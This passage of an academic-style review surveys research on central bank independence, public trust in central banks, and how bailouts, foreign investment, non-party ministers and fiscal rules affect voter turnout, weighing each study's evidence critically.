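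*Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) reports that the average score on this index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 in the 1970s to 0.69 in 2018–2023. Among advanced economies, it rose from 0.48 to 0.77. The paper counts 348 reforms that increased independence between 1972 and 2023 and 95 that reduced it. The trend has continued despite recent political attacks. IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, counts 35 increases and 7 reductions since 2016.

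Such scores can change for reasons that few citizens would notice. According to Baumann and colleagues, Australia's score fell in 2002, when the treasurer took over the governor-general's power to appoint the governor and board, and board members lost their guaranteed five-year terms. The scores can also miss widely noticed changes. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, note that President Erdogan of Turkey fired three central bank governors in less than two years because they would not follow his economic views. In Hungary, Viktor Orban's government publicly attacked the governor and then packed the board with loyalists.

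Less visible pressure is also common. Binder found that about 10 per cent of the central banks in her study came under political pressure in an average year, including some with strong legal protection. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque describe a "seesaw effect", in which a government that has granted independence by law tries to regain control through appointments.

Researchers have often used early departures of governors as a sign of weak independence in practice, but a governor who gives in to the government has no need to leave. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan studied around 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and found that when populist rhetoric increased within a country, legal independence fell by 4.6 percentage points on one index and 11.7 on another. Yet populist governments were no more likely than others to replace governors before their terms ended. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that pressure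 alone was often enough. The choice of governor still seems to matter. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000 and found higher and more volatile inflation under governors whose appointments were politically motivated.

### Whether independence lowers inflation

The case for removing monetary policy from voters' control depends on whether doing so lowers inflation. Early evidence seemed strong. A 2026 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements recalls that Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen OECD countries and found lower inflation in those with more independent central banks. But the countries differ in many other ways that could explain this result. For example, a public that hates inflation may insist on an independent central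 bank, but would probably have had low inflation without one.

Athanasopoulos and colleagues followed 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and accounted for inflation's tendency to persist from one year to the next. They estimate that a move from the bottom quarter of the independence index to the top would eventually lower annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in an advanced economy and 10.3 points in a developing one. The effect builds slowly, which is plausible because people need time to see whether a government will respect its new law. Average inflation was also lower after a country's largest reform, at 5.2 per cent compared with 10.2 per cent before it. That comparison is weaker evidence, because inflation fell in much of the world during those decades.

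Baumann and colleagues reached a different result with data on 60 countries from 1998 to 2010. They modelled why countries adopt independence, including past inflation and pressure from the IMF, and then estimated what inflation would have been with and without it. In a VoxEU column, they report that ten years of legal independence changed inflation in 2010 by 0.01 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.48 to 1.50. Other assumptions gave reductions of up to 0.61 points. The interval is too wide to rule out a useful effect, since a reduction of nearly 1.5 points would matter a great deal to a country aiming for 2 per cent inflation.

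The periods studied may explain much of the disagreement. By 1998 many rich countries had already reformed their central banks and brought inflation down, leaving less inflation for independence to reduce. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) also found no significant effect of independence in 37 advanced economies during the calm decades before the financial crisis. Central banks performed better in countries with better institutions generally. In the 2022 inflation surge, a country's reliance on imports from Russia mattered most, especially in combination with its growth after the pandemic.

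Surveys of the research also disagree. Kokoszczyński and Mackiewicz-Łyziak (2023), in *Central bank independence and inflation*, see no stable general pattern, even among similar countries. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that legal independence is a weak predictor of price stability. But Athanasopoulos and colleagues write that studies from the past two decades have largely linked greater independence to lower inflation in the short run, particularly in advanced economies.

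Jung and colleagues found that in democracies, independence reduced excess money growth and made central banks more credible. They found no significant effects in autocracies, where a ruler can more easily ignore the law. To isolate the effect of independence, they used the influence of reforms in neighbouring countries. This works only if neighbours' reforms have no other link to inflation, which is doubtful in places such as eastern Europe in the 1990s, where central bank laws came alongside many other market reforms.

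Independence probably helps most where inflation is high and the government obeys the law. In rich democracies, estimates of its effect on inflation range from none to a reduction of nearly four points, so voters there have given up the choice of λ for a benefit of uncertain size.

### Trust in central banks

If output legitimacy works as its supporters hope, citizens should trust a central bank that controls inflation, even though they have no say in its decisions. The longest record of trust in the ECB comes from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Ehrmann uses it to calculate net trust, the share of people who "tend to trust" the bank minus the share who tend not to. Net trust was between 20 and 30 per cent for most of the bank's first decade, then fell to about −20 per cent after the financial and debt crises. Among people with an opinion, the share who trusted the bank fell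 from over 60 per cent to about 40 per cent. Trust began to recover around 2014 and kept rising during the pandemic, but in autumn 2023 it was still below its earlier level.

The Bank of England surveys people on a narrower question, how satisfied they are with the way it sets interest rates to control inflation. Net satisfaction was 40 to 50 per cent in the early 2000s, fell to single figures, recovered to between 20 and 30 per cent, and then dropped to −20 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, after inflation surged. The same surge hardly affected trust in the ECB in the Eurobarometer data.

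One explanation is that many Europeans do not judge the ECB separately from the rest of the EU. Eurobarometer includes separate questions on trust in the EU, the Commission, the European Parliament and the ECB. In the first six years that it covered the ECB, 28 per cent of respondents gave the same answer for all four, and the proportion has since risen to 58 per cent. The ECB's own consumer survey, in which people rated their trust from 0 to 10, did record a fall during the inflation surge.

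Rehm and Ulrich used 50 Eurobarometer surveys from 1999 to 2023 to test whether the ECB lost trust through its huge government bond purchases, which critics challenged in court as exceeding its mandate. They found that trust depended mainly on how well people's own national economies were doing. Ehrmann describes a similar study by Bursian and Fürth, who found that growth raised trust and unemployment lowered it between 1999 and 2010. After they accounted for these conditions, missing the inflation target made no difference. However, inflation was fairly close to target in those years, and later research suggests that people start to blame the bank only when inflation is high enough to worry them.

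This weakens the case that trust can replace elections as a form of accountability. The ECB loses trust when unemployment rises, although it cannot control national employment policy. It can also stretch its mandate without losing trust if the economy is doing well. People may not know whom they should be judging. In a Dutch survey that Ehrmann cites, most respondents thought the government was responsible for stable prices. Trust in politics fell along with trust in the central banks during the inflation surge, so delegation did not prevent politicians from being blamed.

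Public trust affects how well a central bank can resist political pressure. In May 1974 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, wrote to his party's leaders that they should avoid a public conflict with the Bundesbank, the country's central bank, because "public opinion would not stand on our side". Ehrmann and Fratzscher later found that national politicians were more likely to press the European Central Bank for looser policy when public trust in it was low.

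### Who wants an independent central bank

People can trust a central bank without wanting it to be independent, and experiments in the United States suggest that many have never considered the alternative. DiGiuseppe and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Americans in August 2024, when it was unclear whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would win the presidency. They first explained how the central bank, the Federal Reserve, sets interest rates and why politicians cannot easily remove its leaders. Nearly half of respondents wanted to leave its independence unchanged, about 30 per cent wanted less of it and under 20 per cent wanted more. Democrats and Republicans gave very similar answers.

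The researchers then told a randomly chosen group that the president would probably gain the power if the Fed lost its independence. This raised support for independence by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). DiGiuseppe and colleagues then combined this group with two others that also read a prediction about the election, and estimated an effect of 0.41 standard deviations on people who remembered the message. The claim that support for curbing the Fed fell by up to 40 per cent of a standard deviation is based on that estimate.

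Among party supporters, the message raised support for independence by 0.44 standard deviations when it came with a forecast that the other party would probably win, but by only 0.15 when the forecast favored their own party. In the comparison the researchers had planned in advance, with people who read only about the president's power, a forecast favoring their own party reduced support by 0.13 standard deviations, while one favoring the other party raised it by an amount that was not statistically significant. Most of the difference came from Democrats.

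After Trump won, the researchers questioned 1,022 of the same people again. Democrats had become more supportive of independence and Republicans less. Many Democrats who had been content with the existing level now wanted more independence, and some who had wanted less now wanted no change. A sizeable group of Republicans went from wanting no change to wanting less. More than three months had passed, so something other than the election could have caused these shifts, but few other events would have moved the two parties in opposite directions.

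These respondents apparently saw independence as a way to keep power from a president they disliked, and they don't seem to have been thinking about the inflation bias. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers when asked whether higher or lower interest rates would suit them personally, and those answers made no significant difference to how people responded to the message. The experiment offered only one alternative to the Fed. A proposal to give Congress more power over interest rates, or to let voters elect the Fed's leaders, might have produced a different response.

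Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025), in *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, surveyed more than 5,600 Americans on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, and asked whether the Fed favoured either party. About 57 per cent thought it was neutral, 31 per cent thought it favoured the party they opposed and 12 per cent thought it favoured their own. Those who thought it favoured the party they opposed trusted it least and considered it the least independent. The direction of causation is uncertain, since people who already distrust the Fed may call it partisan for that reason.

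The survey also included an experiment. One group read about the Fed's structure, including its governors' 14-year terms. A second read about its aims of high employment and stable prices, described as benefiting everyone. A third read about its success in bringing inflation down from 9 per cent to about 3 per cent. A control group read none of these messages. A week later, about 70 per cent of the participants answered further questions. All three messages had made people more likely to consider the Fed neutral. The messages about structure and aims had also increased trust that it cared about the well-being of all Americans, but no message had clearly affected trust in its ability to manage inflation and unemployment.

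Only the message about aims made people more likely to rate the Fed as more independent than before. The message about structure did not, although it described the legal protections that make the Fed independent. People may be using "independent" to mean something like "not working for the other side". Among Republicans, those who thought the Fed favoured their party gave it lower scores for freedom from government approval and for control of its own budget. Kuang and colleagues suspect that these respondents expected Trump to bring the Fed closer to him and did not mind.

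### Voice, efficacy and turnout

No study appears to isolate an effect of central bank independence on turnout or political efficacy. The nearest evidence concerns whether people distrust the ECB because they cannot influence it. Kaltenthaler, Anderson and Miller (2010), in *Accountability and independent central banks*, asked whether Europeans who distrusted the bank disliked its policies or thought they could not control it. They concluded that people distrusted the bank because they believed it could not be counted on to do the job Europeans had given it. Farvaque, Hayat and Mihailov (2017), in *Who Supports the ECB?*, describe this finding in terms closer to a lack of influence, saying that distrust was stronger among people who thought the bank was too autonomous to reflect their preferences.

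This is only weak evidence for Hay's view that people resent decisions they cannot influence. Kaltenthaler and colleagues studied attitudes to one institution, the ECB, and someone who thinks it ignores them may still believe that their own government listens. A person who already distrusts the bank, perhaps because of unemployment at home, may also be more inclined to complain about its autonomy.

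Because countries reformed at different times, comparing turnout or external efficacy before and after reform would be a more direct test, but governments rarely change a central bank law in isolation. Baumann and colleagues list high inflation, a recent election, an IMF loan and entry into a currency union among the circumstances that lead to reform, and any of these could affect turnout by itself. Few countries also have survey data spanning the reform that use the same efficacy questions throughout.

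Central bank independence probably has little direct effect on whether people feel that their vote counts. Most respondents in the Dutch survey thought the government still controls inflation, and people who think this have little reason to feel that their vote matters less because a central bank sets interest rates. Independence could still affect them indirectly, if parties that no longer control interest rates have less to offer them at elections.

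## Voter turnout when markets and lenders limit national policy

A government can also lose control of economic policy without delegating it. Investors may sell their assets and leave if it raises taxes, and foreign lenders may withhold a loan until it cuts pensions. People may then see less reason to vote, since any winner will have to adopt much the same policies. There is more evidence for this than for any effect of central bank independence on turnout. But much of it comes from countries in deep recession, and recessions can lower turnout for other reasons.

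### The calculus of voting

Researchers usually start from a model that Anthony Downs proposed in 1957 and that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook extended in 1968:

R = pB − C + D

R is a person's net reward from voting, and she votes if it is above zero. p is the probability that her vote decides the election, and B is how much better off she would be if her side won. C is the burden of voting, mostly time and trouble. D is what she gets from voting itself, such as the feeling of having done her duty or stood up for her party.

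Outside constraints reduce B, the benefit a voter expects if their preferred party wins. If a lender has already fixed the pension age, a voter gains little when the party that promised to lower it wins. In *Compensation or Constraint?*, Marshall and Fisher (2013) use this reasoning to predict that turnout will fall as governments come to depend on international investors.

B has little effect on turnout in the model because p is so small. Suppose that a voter has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the election (p), that victory for her side is worth £1,000 to her (B), and that voting costs her £1 of her time. Then pB is £0.01, and she votes only if D is worth more than £0.99. If a constraint halves the value of winning, pB falls to £0.005 and D must exceed £0.995. Only people whose D lies between those two figures stop voting. If D were spread evenly from zero to £2 across the electorate,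 they would make up 0.25% of it. Even if winning were worth nothing, turnout would be only half a percentage point lower than without the constraint.

Studies of constrained governments report that turnout falls by about five percentage points. In the example, a fall that large would require everyone's D to drop by about 10p. So the cause must be a weaker sense of duty, less pleasure in expressing a view, or less effort by others to get people to the polls.

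Voters who care about other people are a possible exception. If the voter in the example also values the benefit of victory to each of a million fellow citizens at 10p, B rises to £101,000 and pB to £1.01. Halving B then lowers pB by about 50p, which is enough to keep many people at home.

Nils Steiner, a political scientist at Mainz, has argued that the sense of duty to vote (D) depends on the benefit a voter expects if the preferred side wins (B). *Why vote when you cannot choose?* (Turnbull-Dugarte 2020) recounts his argument that people feel this duty because voting lets them choose between programmes a government could carry out, and that without such a choice the duty loses its purpose. This would explain how a change in B too small to affect a selfish calculation could still lower turnout. Marshall and Fisher add explanations that do not depend on duty: when less policy is at stake,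 parties may spend less on campaigns, unions may make less effort to bring out their members, and friends who talk about politics less may put less pressure on one another to vote.

### Foreign investors and falling turnout

In 2010 Steiner compared parliamentary elections in 23 established democracies between 1965 and 2006. Pacific Standard's *Does Globalization Depress Voter Participation?* reports that he found, using three measures of integration and two of turnout, that turnout was lower where economies were more integrated with the rest of the world. He called integration "a central cause of the general decline in turnout". But when Marshall and Fisher reran his models to compare each country only with itself at other times, no significant relationship remained. Highly integrated countries may have had low turnout for some lasting reason unrelated to integration.

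Marshall and Fisher then did their own study of up to 259 elections in 23 OECD countries from 1970 to 2007. Turnout fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points while foreign investment grew enormously. This alone is weak evidence that investment lowered turnout, since other things, such as home computer use, also grew in those decades. So they removed each country's long-run trends and tested whether turnout fell below its trend when foreign investment rose above its own.

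Democratic Audit's *Economic globalisation reduces electoral turnout* (2015) concludes that, as predicted, globalisation lowers turnout through investment rather than trade. A fund manager can sell shares in a few seconds if a new government looks hostile to business, but a country's exports depend on skills and factories that change slowly. About a third of trade between rich countries takes place inside single companies, which makes it even harder to redirect.

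The results fit this expectation. Trade had no detectable effect. All three measures of foreign ownership were associated with lower turnout, and the association was strongest for portfolio equity, meaning small shareholdings that investors can sell easily. Marshall and Fisher estimate that a rise in these cross-border shareholdings from 20 to 40 per cent of GDP would lower turnout by about 1.6 points at the next election. By their estimates, the growth of these shareholdings over the whole period would account for 6.1 points of the average decline in turnout, or about two-thirds of it.

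The figures for individual countries are less persuasive.

| Country and period | Predicted change from shareholdings (points) | Actual change in turnout (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, 1970–2007 | −10.3 | −17.2 |
| Ireland, 1973–2007 | −11.2 | −9.6 |
| Denmark, 1971–2007 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| United Kingdom, 1970–2005 | −3.4 | −12.8 |
| Netherlands, 1971–2006 | −2.8 | +1.3 |
| Average of all countries | −6.1 | −8.9 |

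Across all the countries, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes is only 0.16. Other things also affect turnout, so the two columns need not match closely. Still, the two-thirds figure comes from applying an effect estimated from short-run movements around the trend to the trend itself. Marshall and Fisher think this probably understates the effect, because removing the trends may also have removed some of foreign ownership's influence. But if ownership had been the main cause of the long decline, turnout would probably have fallen most where ownership grew most, and that pattern is very weak.

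The link between greater foreign ownership and a dip in turnout is more robust. It held when each country was dropped in turn, when tax havens were left out, and when EU members and other countries were analysed separately. It also held when the study's measures were added to a model in which turnout falls as generations with weaker voting habits replace older ones.

Marshall and Fisher also tested the opposite prediction, that globalisation raises turnout. Governments might spend more to compensate workers who lose from open markets, which would raise the stakes of elections for everyone. Higher public spending was associated with higher turnout, by about 0.2 points for each extra percentage point of GDP. But foreign ownership was associated with lower spending, which slightly added to the fall in turnout.

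### Whether voters notice the constraint

Because national statistics don't record what voters think, Marshall and Fisher turned to an international election survey. They found some signs that rising globalisation lowered voters' sense of political efficacy and turnout, but the results were not robust. They also cite conflicting research on whether people notice that their governments have less power. Timothy Hellwig found that people in nine of ten rich countries, all but the United States, were more likely to blame the world economy than their own government for national economic conditions. Jack Vowles, however, found no link between a country's trade or financial integration and whether its citizens thought it mattered who was in power.

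Hellwig and Samuels (2007), in *Voting in open economies*, studied elections in 75 countries over 27 years and found that the state of the economy had less influence on support for the government in more open economies. This may be because voters there believe, rightly or wrongly, that ministers cannot control the economy, and so have less reason to reward or punish them for it.

The most direct evidence comes from Britain's 2001 general election, when turnout fell by 12 points to 59 per cent. Steiner (2014), in *Economic Globalisation, the Perceived Room to Manoeuvre of National Governments*, used a survey that had followed the same voters since 1997. After the election, 2,333 of them answered a question about how much influence British governments have on the economy "in today's worldwide economy". Nearly half chose "hardly any" or "not very much".

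People who thought the government had a great deal of influence were about 11 percentage points more likely to report having voted than otherwise similar people who thought it had hardly any. The difference was 15 points among people on the left or in the centre and 5 points among those on the right. Steiner had predicted this gap between the two groups, because British politicians used globalisation mainly to rule out traditional left-wing policies such as high taxes on companies. But it could be due to chance, as it was statistically significant only for a related question about how much difference it makes who wins a general election.

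Steiner may have cause and effect the wrong way round. Someone who stayed at home because she was fed up with politics might later justify it by saying that governments have no power anyway. Steiner replies that more than 100 questions separated the one about voting from the one about government influence, so few people would still have been trying to justify themselves. He also controlled for political interest, party loyalty, efficacy and sense of duty. When he included all of these and perceived differences between the two main parties, the link between perceived government influence and voting was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The evidence comes from one election and is only suggestive.

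The link between turnout and belief in the government's power remained after Steiner accounted for whether people thought everyone had a duty to vote, so it does not arise simply because dutiful citizens believe their government has more power. But the survey included the question about duty only in 1997, so it cannot show whether people lost their sense of duty after coming to see the government as powerless, as Steiner's argument requires.

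Respondents had also been hearing for years that governments had less power. Labour's 1997 manifesto accepted the global economy "as a reality", and Steiner describes how the party used global competition to explain its move to the centre. In Colin Hay's terms, its leaders had moved economic policy towards the realm of necessity. Marshall and Fisher point out that voters need only believe in a constraint for it to affect turnout. On that view, a party could lower turnout by exaggerating its own helplessness, even if it had given up no power.

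### Turnout after the eurozone bailouts

During the eurozone crisis, the constraints on national policy were explicit. Greece, Ireland and Portugal each signed a memorandum listing the cuts and reforms they would make in return for loans from the EU and the International Monetary Fund. Spain and Italy received similar demands from the European Central Bank in 2011, as a condition for any future help. Spain later signed a memorandum to rescue its banks, and Cyprus signed a memorandum in 2013. Some of the demands also bound future governments. Spain, for instance, changed its constitution to limit deficits and debt, so voters could not easily undo those limits by electing a new government.

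Turnout fell sharply in several of these countries. *Participation in hard times* (Häusermann, Kurer and Wüest, 2018) compares the last election before 2008 with later ones and reports falls from 76 to 69 per cent in Spain, 84 to 75 in Italy and 89 to 79 in Cyprus. Portugal's turnout fell less, from 64 to 60. In Greece, turnout fell from 74 per cent to 63 in January 2015 and then to 56 that September, two months after the government had accepted lenders' terms that voters had rejected in a referendum.

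Turnbull-Dugarte compared the change in turnout in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain with that in ten other western European countries. The two groups had similar turnout before the crisis. Afterwards, turnout in the five fell by 5.7 percentage points more than in the others, after he accounted for budget deficits and earlier turnout. In European Social Survey data from 113,953 respondents between 2002 and 2017, he also found that people in a country under intervention were about five percentage points less likely to report having voted. This estimate barely changed when he accounted for deficits or unemployment, or when he left out any one of the five countries.

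He also reports that the effect was confined to people with more than about eleven years of education and to those in the centre or on the left, but the statistical evidence for these limits is weaker than that suggests. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be about the same size in both, and the direct tests in his appendix found no significant difference by education or by position on the left–right scale. A difference by ideology would make sense, because the lenders wanted spending cuts and weaker job protection, which many right-wing voters favoured anyway, so those voters would not feel they had lost a choice. The tests did find that intervention reduced voting significantly more among people who followed politics closely. That supports the idea that people have to know about a constraint before it can put them off voting.

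Five countries are not many, and their turnout may have been following a different trend from the rest. Schraff and Schimmelfennig (2019), in *Eurozone bailouts and national democracy*, addressed this with a synthetic control. The method combines countries that had no bailout into an artificial country whose turnout matches that of, say, Portugal before its bailout. The difference in turnout after the bailout is the estimated effect. They too found that bailouts lowered turnout, but the effects disappeared after several years and varied strongly from one bailout to another.

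The effect on turnout disappeared after the loans ended, even though the debt limits stayed in place. This is hard to explain if constraint alone keeps people from voting. Either people stopped thinking about the limits once the lenders' inspectors were no longer in the news, or something more temporary, such as the recession, had kept them from voting.

### Educated voters and the sense of influence

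Häusermann and colleagues examined why highly educated people stopped voting during the crisis. In the countries hit hardest, turnout fell by 7 points among this group, almost as much as the 8.5 points among everyone else. Graduates had lost far less, and across the EU their employment grew even in 2009. Most explanations of low turnout in hard times do not readily explain this decline, because they concern poorer people, who lose jobs and have less time and energy for politics.

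The proposed explanation is that educated people understood better how little the next government would be able to do. The study tested this with European Social Survey data for 28 countries from 2006 to 2012, measuring constraint by the budget deficit, the interest rate on government bonds and whether the country was receiving a bailout with conditions attached. In countries under little constraint, people at the top of the education scale were about 10 percentage points more likely to vote than those at the bottom. This gap shrank as constraint grew and vanished in the most constrained countries. The pattern was stronger among people aged 35 or under, who have had less time to make voting a habit.

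When Häusermann and colleagues repeated the analysis for each round of the survey, the link between constraint and a smaller education gap in turnout was clear only in 2010. It was borderline in 2008 (p = 0.08). There was no significant link in 2006, as one would expect before the crisis, or in 2012, even though bond rates were then at their highest and lenders were still imposing conditions. Greece was missing from the 2012 sample, which may partly explain that year's result.

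The 2010 result has a timing problem. The survey asks people whether they voted in the last national election, and Greeks interviewed for that round had last voted in October 2009, seven months before the first loan agreement. The lenders' conditions therefore cannot have discouraged them from voting, although the growing deficit might have. The same mismatch could affect Turnbull-Dugarte's survey estimate, but not his 5.7-point figure, which he calculated from official turnout.

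Häusermann and colleagues also measured external efficacy, with a question about how far the government "changes policies in response to what most people think", answered on a scale up to 10. The table gives their model's predicted scores.

| Constraint on government | Upper secondary education or less | Education beyond upper secondary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4.57 | 4.98 | +0.41 |
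| Average | 4.08 | 4.26 | +0.18 |
| Highest | 3.06 | 2.75 | −0.31 |

Highly educated people and others both felt they had less influence where governments were more constrained, but the difference was larger among the highly educated, at 2.2 points compared with 1.5. The highly educated were more confident than others that the government listened in the least constrained countries, but less confident than others in the most constrained ones.

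This is the closest evidence so far for a link between lost control and lost efficacy, and it is much more direct than the findings on trust in central banks. But the question appeared only in the 2012 round, so the figures compare different countries at one moment and do not show that anyone's sense of influence fell. Long before their government borrowed from the EU, people in Portugal may have doubted that it listened to them. Countries with low deficits and cheap credit in 2012 also differed from Portugal in many other ways. Constraint had no significant effect on the education gap in turnout that year, so the lower efficacy of educated people did not clearly reduce their turnout.

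### Separating hardship from constraint

Governments receive bailouts because their economies are in trouble, so recession and constraints on policy usually occur together. Turnbull-Dugarte treats the budget deficit as a sign of economic trouble and includes it to remove the effect of hardship from his estimate. Häusermann and colleagues treat it as a measure of constraint, because a government with a large deficit has little room to spend. Both readings are reasonable, so it is hard to separate the two causes with a statistical model.

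Turnbull-Dugarte admits that poor economic performance and intervention are closely linked, and that people may have stayed home out of anger at the cuts. He relies on the difference between left and right to argue that lack of choice was the real cause. Even if that difference were statistically reliable, anger would explain it just as well. Left-wing voters disliked the cuts more, and in Spain a Socialist government had introduced them. A supporter who felt betrayed by the party might refuse to vote for it without concluding that the election had no effect on policy.

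The fall in turnout among educated people is better evidence that limits on national policy discouraged voting, since they suffered less from the recession. But turnout fell by a similar amount among everyone else. Häusermann and colleagues therefore need one cause for graduates and probably another for the less educated, who were losing jobs and income. A simpler explanation would be a single cause for both groups, such as disgust with the politicians who had let the crisis happen.

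Marshall and Fisher's study found that turnout dips when foreign investment rises. Economic hardship is an unlikely reason, because the study ends in 2007, before the financial crisis, and foreign investment tends to bring growth. However, foreign shareholdings are only a rough measure of how much a government's choices are limited. Fiscal rules limit them more explicitly, and researchers have found no comparable effect of those rules on turnout.

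Cal Le Gall took another approach, using surveys from the 2009 and 2014 European elections that asked people who they thought was in charge. According to Turnbull-Dugarte, people in the 2009 survey who thought the EU had a major role in what happened in their country were less likely to vote in national elections. In 2014 the effect did not appear consistently. If bailouts had led people to believe that national elections no longer decided much, the link should have been stronger in 2014, after the worst of the crisis.

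Nobody appears to have repeated the main studies with newer elections since 2023. Le Gall, Van Ingelgom and Dupuy (2024), in *Perceived constraints from European and international integration*, observe that few researchers have tested how a loss of national autonomy would lead an individual to abstain. They examine one possibility, that people first stop feeling represented and then stop voting. A survey that followed the same people through a bailout could test this properly. It would show whether those who came to see their government as powerless were the ones who stopped voting, and whether they had also lost their jobs.

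## Voter turnout under fiscal rules and unelected ministers

Governments also limit themselves by passing laws that cap their own borrowing and by appointing ministers who belong to no party. Researchers can use both to test whether turnout falls when elections decide less. Because governments do these things in good times as well as bad, recession interferes less with this test than it does in the eurozone bailouts. Turnout seems to be slightly lower after governments with many non-party ministers, but fiscal rules have no clear effect.

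### Non-party ministers

Angelucci and colleagues studied 371 general elections in 20 Western European countries from the end of the Second World War to 2022. For each election, they recorded the share of ministries, including the prime minister's post, held by people without a party in the last cabinet before the vote. They expected turnout to fall as this share rose, because voters cannot punish such ministers by voting against their party and may conclude that elections have little to do with who governs. They also controlled for compulsory voting, the electoral system, party competition, economic growth, corruption, EU membership and the general decline in turnout.

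Turnout was 3.4 percentage points lower after a cabinet entirely of non-party ministers than after one with none. In comparisons of each country only with itself, the difference was 2.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 5.

Few cabinets are like that. Non-party ministers held 7 per cent of posts on average, which implies a fall in turnout of 0.24 percentage points on the first estimate and 0.19 on the second, or about two voters in every thousand. If they held a third of the posts, turnout would fall by about one point. In the first model, compulsory voting was associated with turnout almost 11 points higher.

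The average also hides how unevenly these ministers are spread. The standard deviation is 19 points, so a few cabinets must have had a great many, and the estimate depends heavily on those cabinets. Some of them may not have really governed. In Greece, for example, a senior judge sometimes heads a caretaker government whose only task is to hold the election. But Angelucci and colleagues also found lower turnout when they used the average share of non-party ministers over the whole parliament, which gives a brief caretaker cabinet less weight. The result also held when they allowed each country its own trend and when they analysed changes from one election to the next.

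Those checks don't account for electoral volatility, which Emanuele and colleagues had linked to non-party ministers and which the turnout model does not measure. If people lose faith in the established parties, some will switch parties and others will stay at home, so non-party ministers and low turnout could appear together without one causing the other.

### Timing and the missing bailout effect

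The link between non-party ministers and turnout seems to have strengthened. Angelucci and colleagues found no link in the first decades after the Second World War, a significant one from the late 1980s, and the strongest one after the 2008 financial crisis. They attribute this to growing pressure on governments from world markets and supranational institutions.

The timing of the effect is less informative than it looks because the model assumes that the effect changes by the same amount every year. Any growing effect would therefore be largest at the end of the period, and the model could not have shown a jump in 2008 or a decline since then. Non-party ministers were also so rare in the early decades that any effect on turnout would have been hard to detect.

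In the same models, turnout in elections held under a bailout agreement with the EU and the International Monetary Fund was no lower than the other factors would predict. In the version that compares each country with itself, it was 0.6 points higher than outside the EU, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. That is hard to reconcile with Turnbull-Dugarte's finding that intervention lowered turnout by 5.7 points.

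Differences in what the two studies counted explain their disagreement better than non-party ministers do. Greece and Italy both had non-party prime ministers during the crisis, which could have hidden an effect of bailouts, but bailouts had no significant effect even when the model left those ministers out. Only about 1 per cent of the 371 elections, or roughly five, took place under a loan agreement, and a margin of error based on so few cases is unreliable. Turnbull-Dugarte also counted Italy, which never signed a loan agreement, and his comparison with other countries over the same years suits the question better. Still, the disagreement adds to the evidence from Schraff and Schimmelfennig that the size of any bailout effect depends on which countries and elections researchers include.

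### Fiscal rules

A national fiscal rule may require a balanced budget, cap spending or debt, or set limits on revenue. Some rules are only stated priorities, while others are in the constitution and have automatic enforcement or an independent council to monitor them (Aaskoven 2024, *Signaling to creditors and voters*). Most research finds that these rules constrain budgets, so according to the calculus of voting, they should lower turnout.

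Aaskoven (2021), in *Fiscal rules and electoral turnout*, compared parliamentary elections in a large group of democracies and found little robust evidence that fiscal rules reduced turnout. He then used European surveys to test whether the rules widened the gap in turnout between income groups. The gap did not change, although one might expect it to widen because poorer people depend more on public spending and so lose more when a rule limits it.

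The third test applied the difference-in-discontinuities method to Italian municipalities. This method measures the turnout gap between towns just above and just below a population threshold at which a fiscal rule starts to apply. Other things, such as the mayor's salary, can also change at that threshold, so the method compares the gap when the rule treated the two groups differently with the gap when it did not. For example, if turnout were two points lower in the larger towns in both periods, the rule would have had no effect. Aaskoven concluded that the Italian evidence supported his other results.

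The three tests have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. A difference in turnout between countries can reflect the debts that led to a fiscal rule rather than the rule itself. The Italian test largely avoids this problem, but it concerns local government, where less is at stake than in a national budget. None of the three tests rules out a small effect.

A fiscal rule might not discourage voters, because parties under a balanced-budget rule can still disagree about whom to tax and which services to cut, and a new majority can often change the rule. Argentina had a Fiscal Responsibility Law from 2000 to 2008 and then loosened its framework, so a party there could credibly promise to spend more.

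Governments may introduce fiscal rules to please voters. Aaskoven found, in data on 170 countries from 1985 to 2015, that governments were more likely to adopt or tighten these rules in election years. Because a new rule usually takes effect after the election, a government can look prudent without making cuts before people vote. New Zealand's finance minister, Ruth Richardson, presented a fiscal responsibility bill in September 1993, two months before an election. Her party narrowly won, and the bill became law the following year. Voters who supported such a government partly because of its rule would have little reason to feel that the rule had taken away their choice.

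### Whether voters notice the constraint

A fiscal rule can discourage people from voting only if they know it exists or feel its effects on what parties offer. Germany's debt brake, one of the better-known rules, has been in the constitution since 2009. Since 2016 it has limited the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35 per cent of GDP.

Germans have opinions about the debt brake without knowing much about the finances it governs. Behringer, Dräger and colleagues, in *News and Views on Public Finances*, found that Germans strongly underestimated the national debt as a share of GDP and overestimated the share of tax revenue spent on interest. On average, they wanted a tighter debt brake. People who want the government to have less freedom to borrow have no obvious reason to stop voting because of a borrowing limit.

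Opinion later became more divided. In 2021, 59 per cent of Germans supported the debt brake and 20 per cent had doubts about it, according to ZEW's *German “Debt Brake” Is Losing Public Approval*. IP Quarterly's *What Germans Think About Debt Brake Reform* reports that only 41 per cent wanted to keep it unchanged before the 2025 federal election. The questions differed, so these figures do not show exactly how far support fell. By then the rule was a campaign issue. The liberal Free Democrats had justified leaving Olaf Scholz's coalition by saying that the government had to respect the debt brake, although 41 per cent of their voters wanted to loosen or abolish it.

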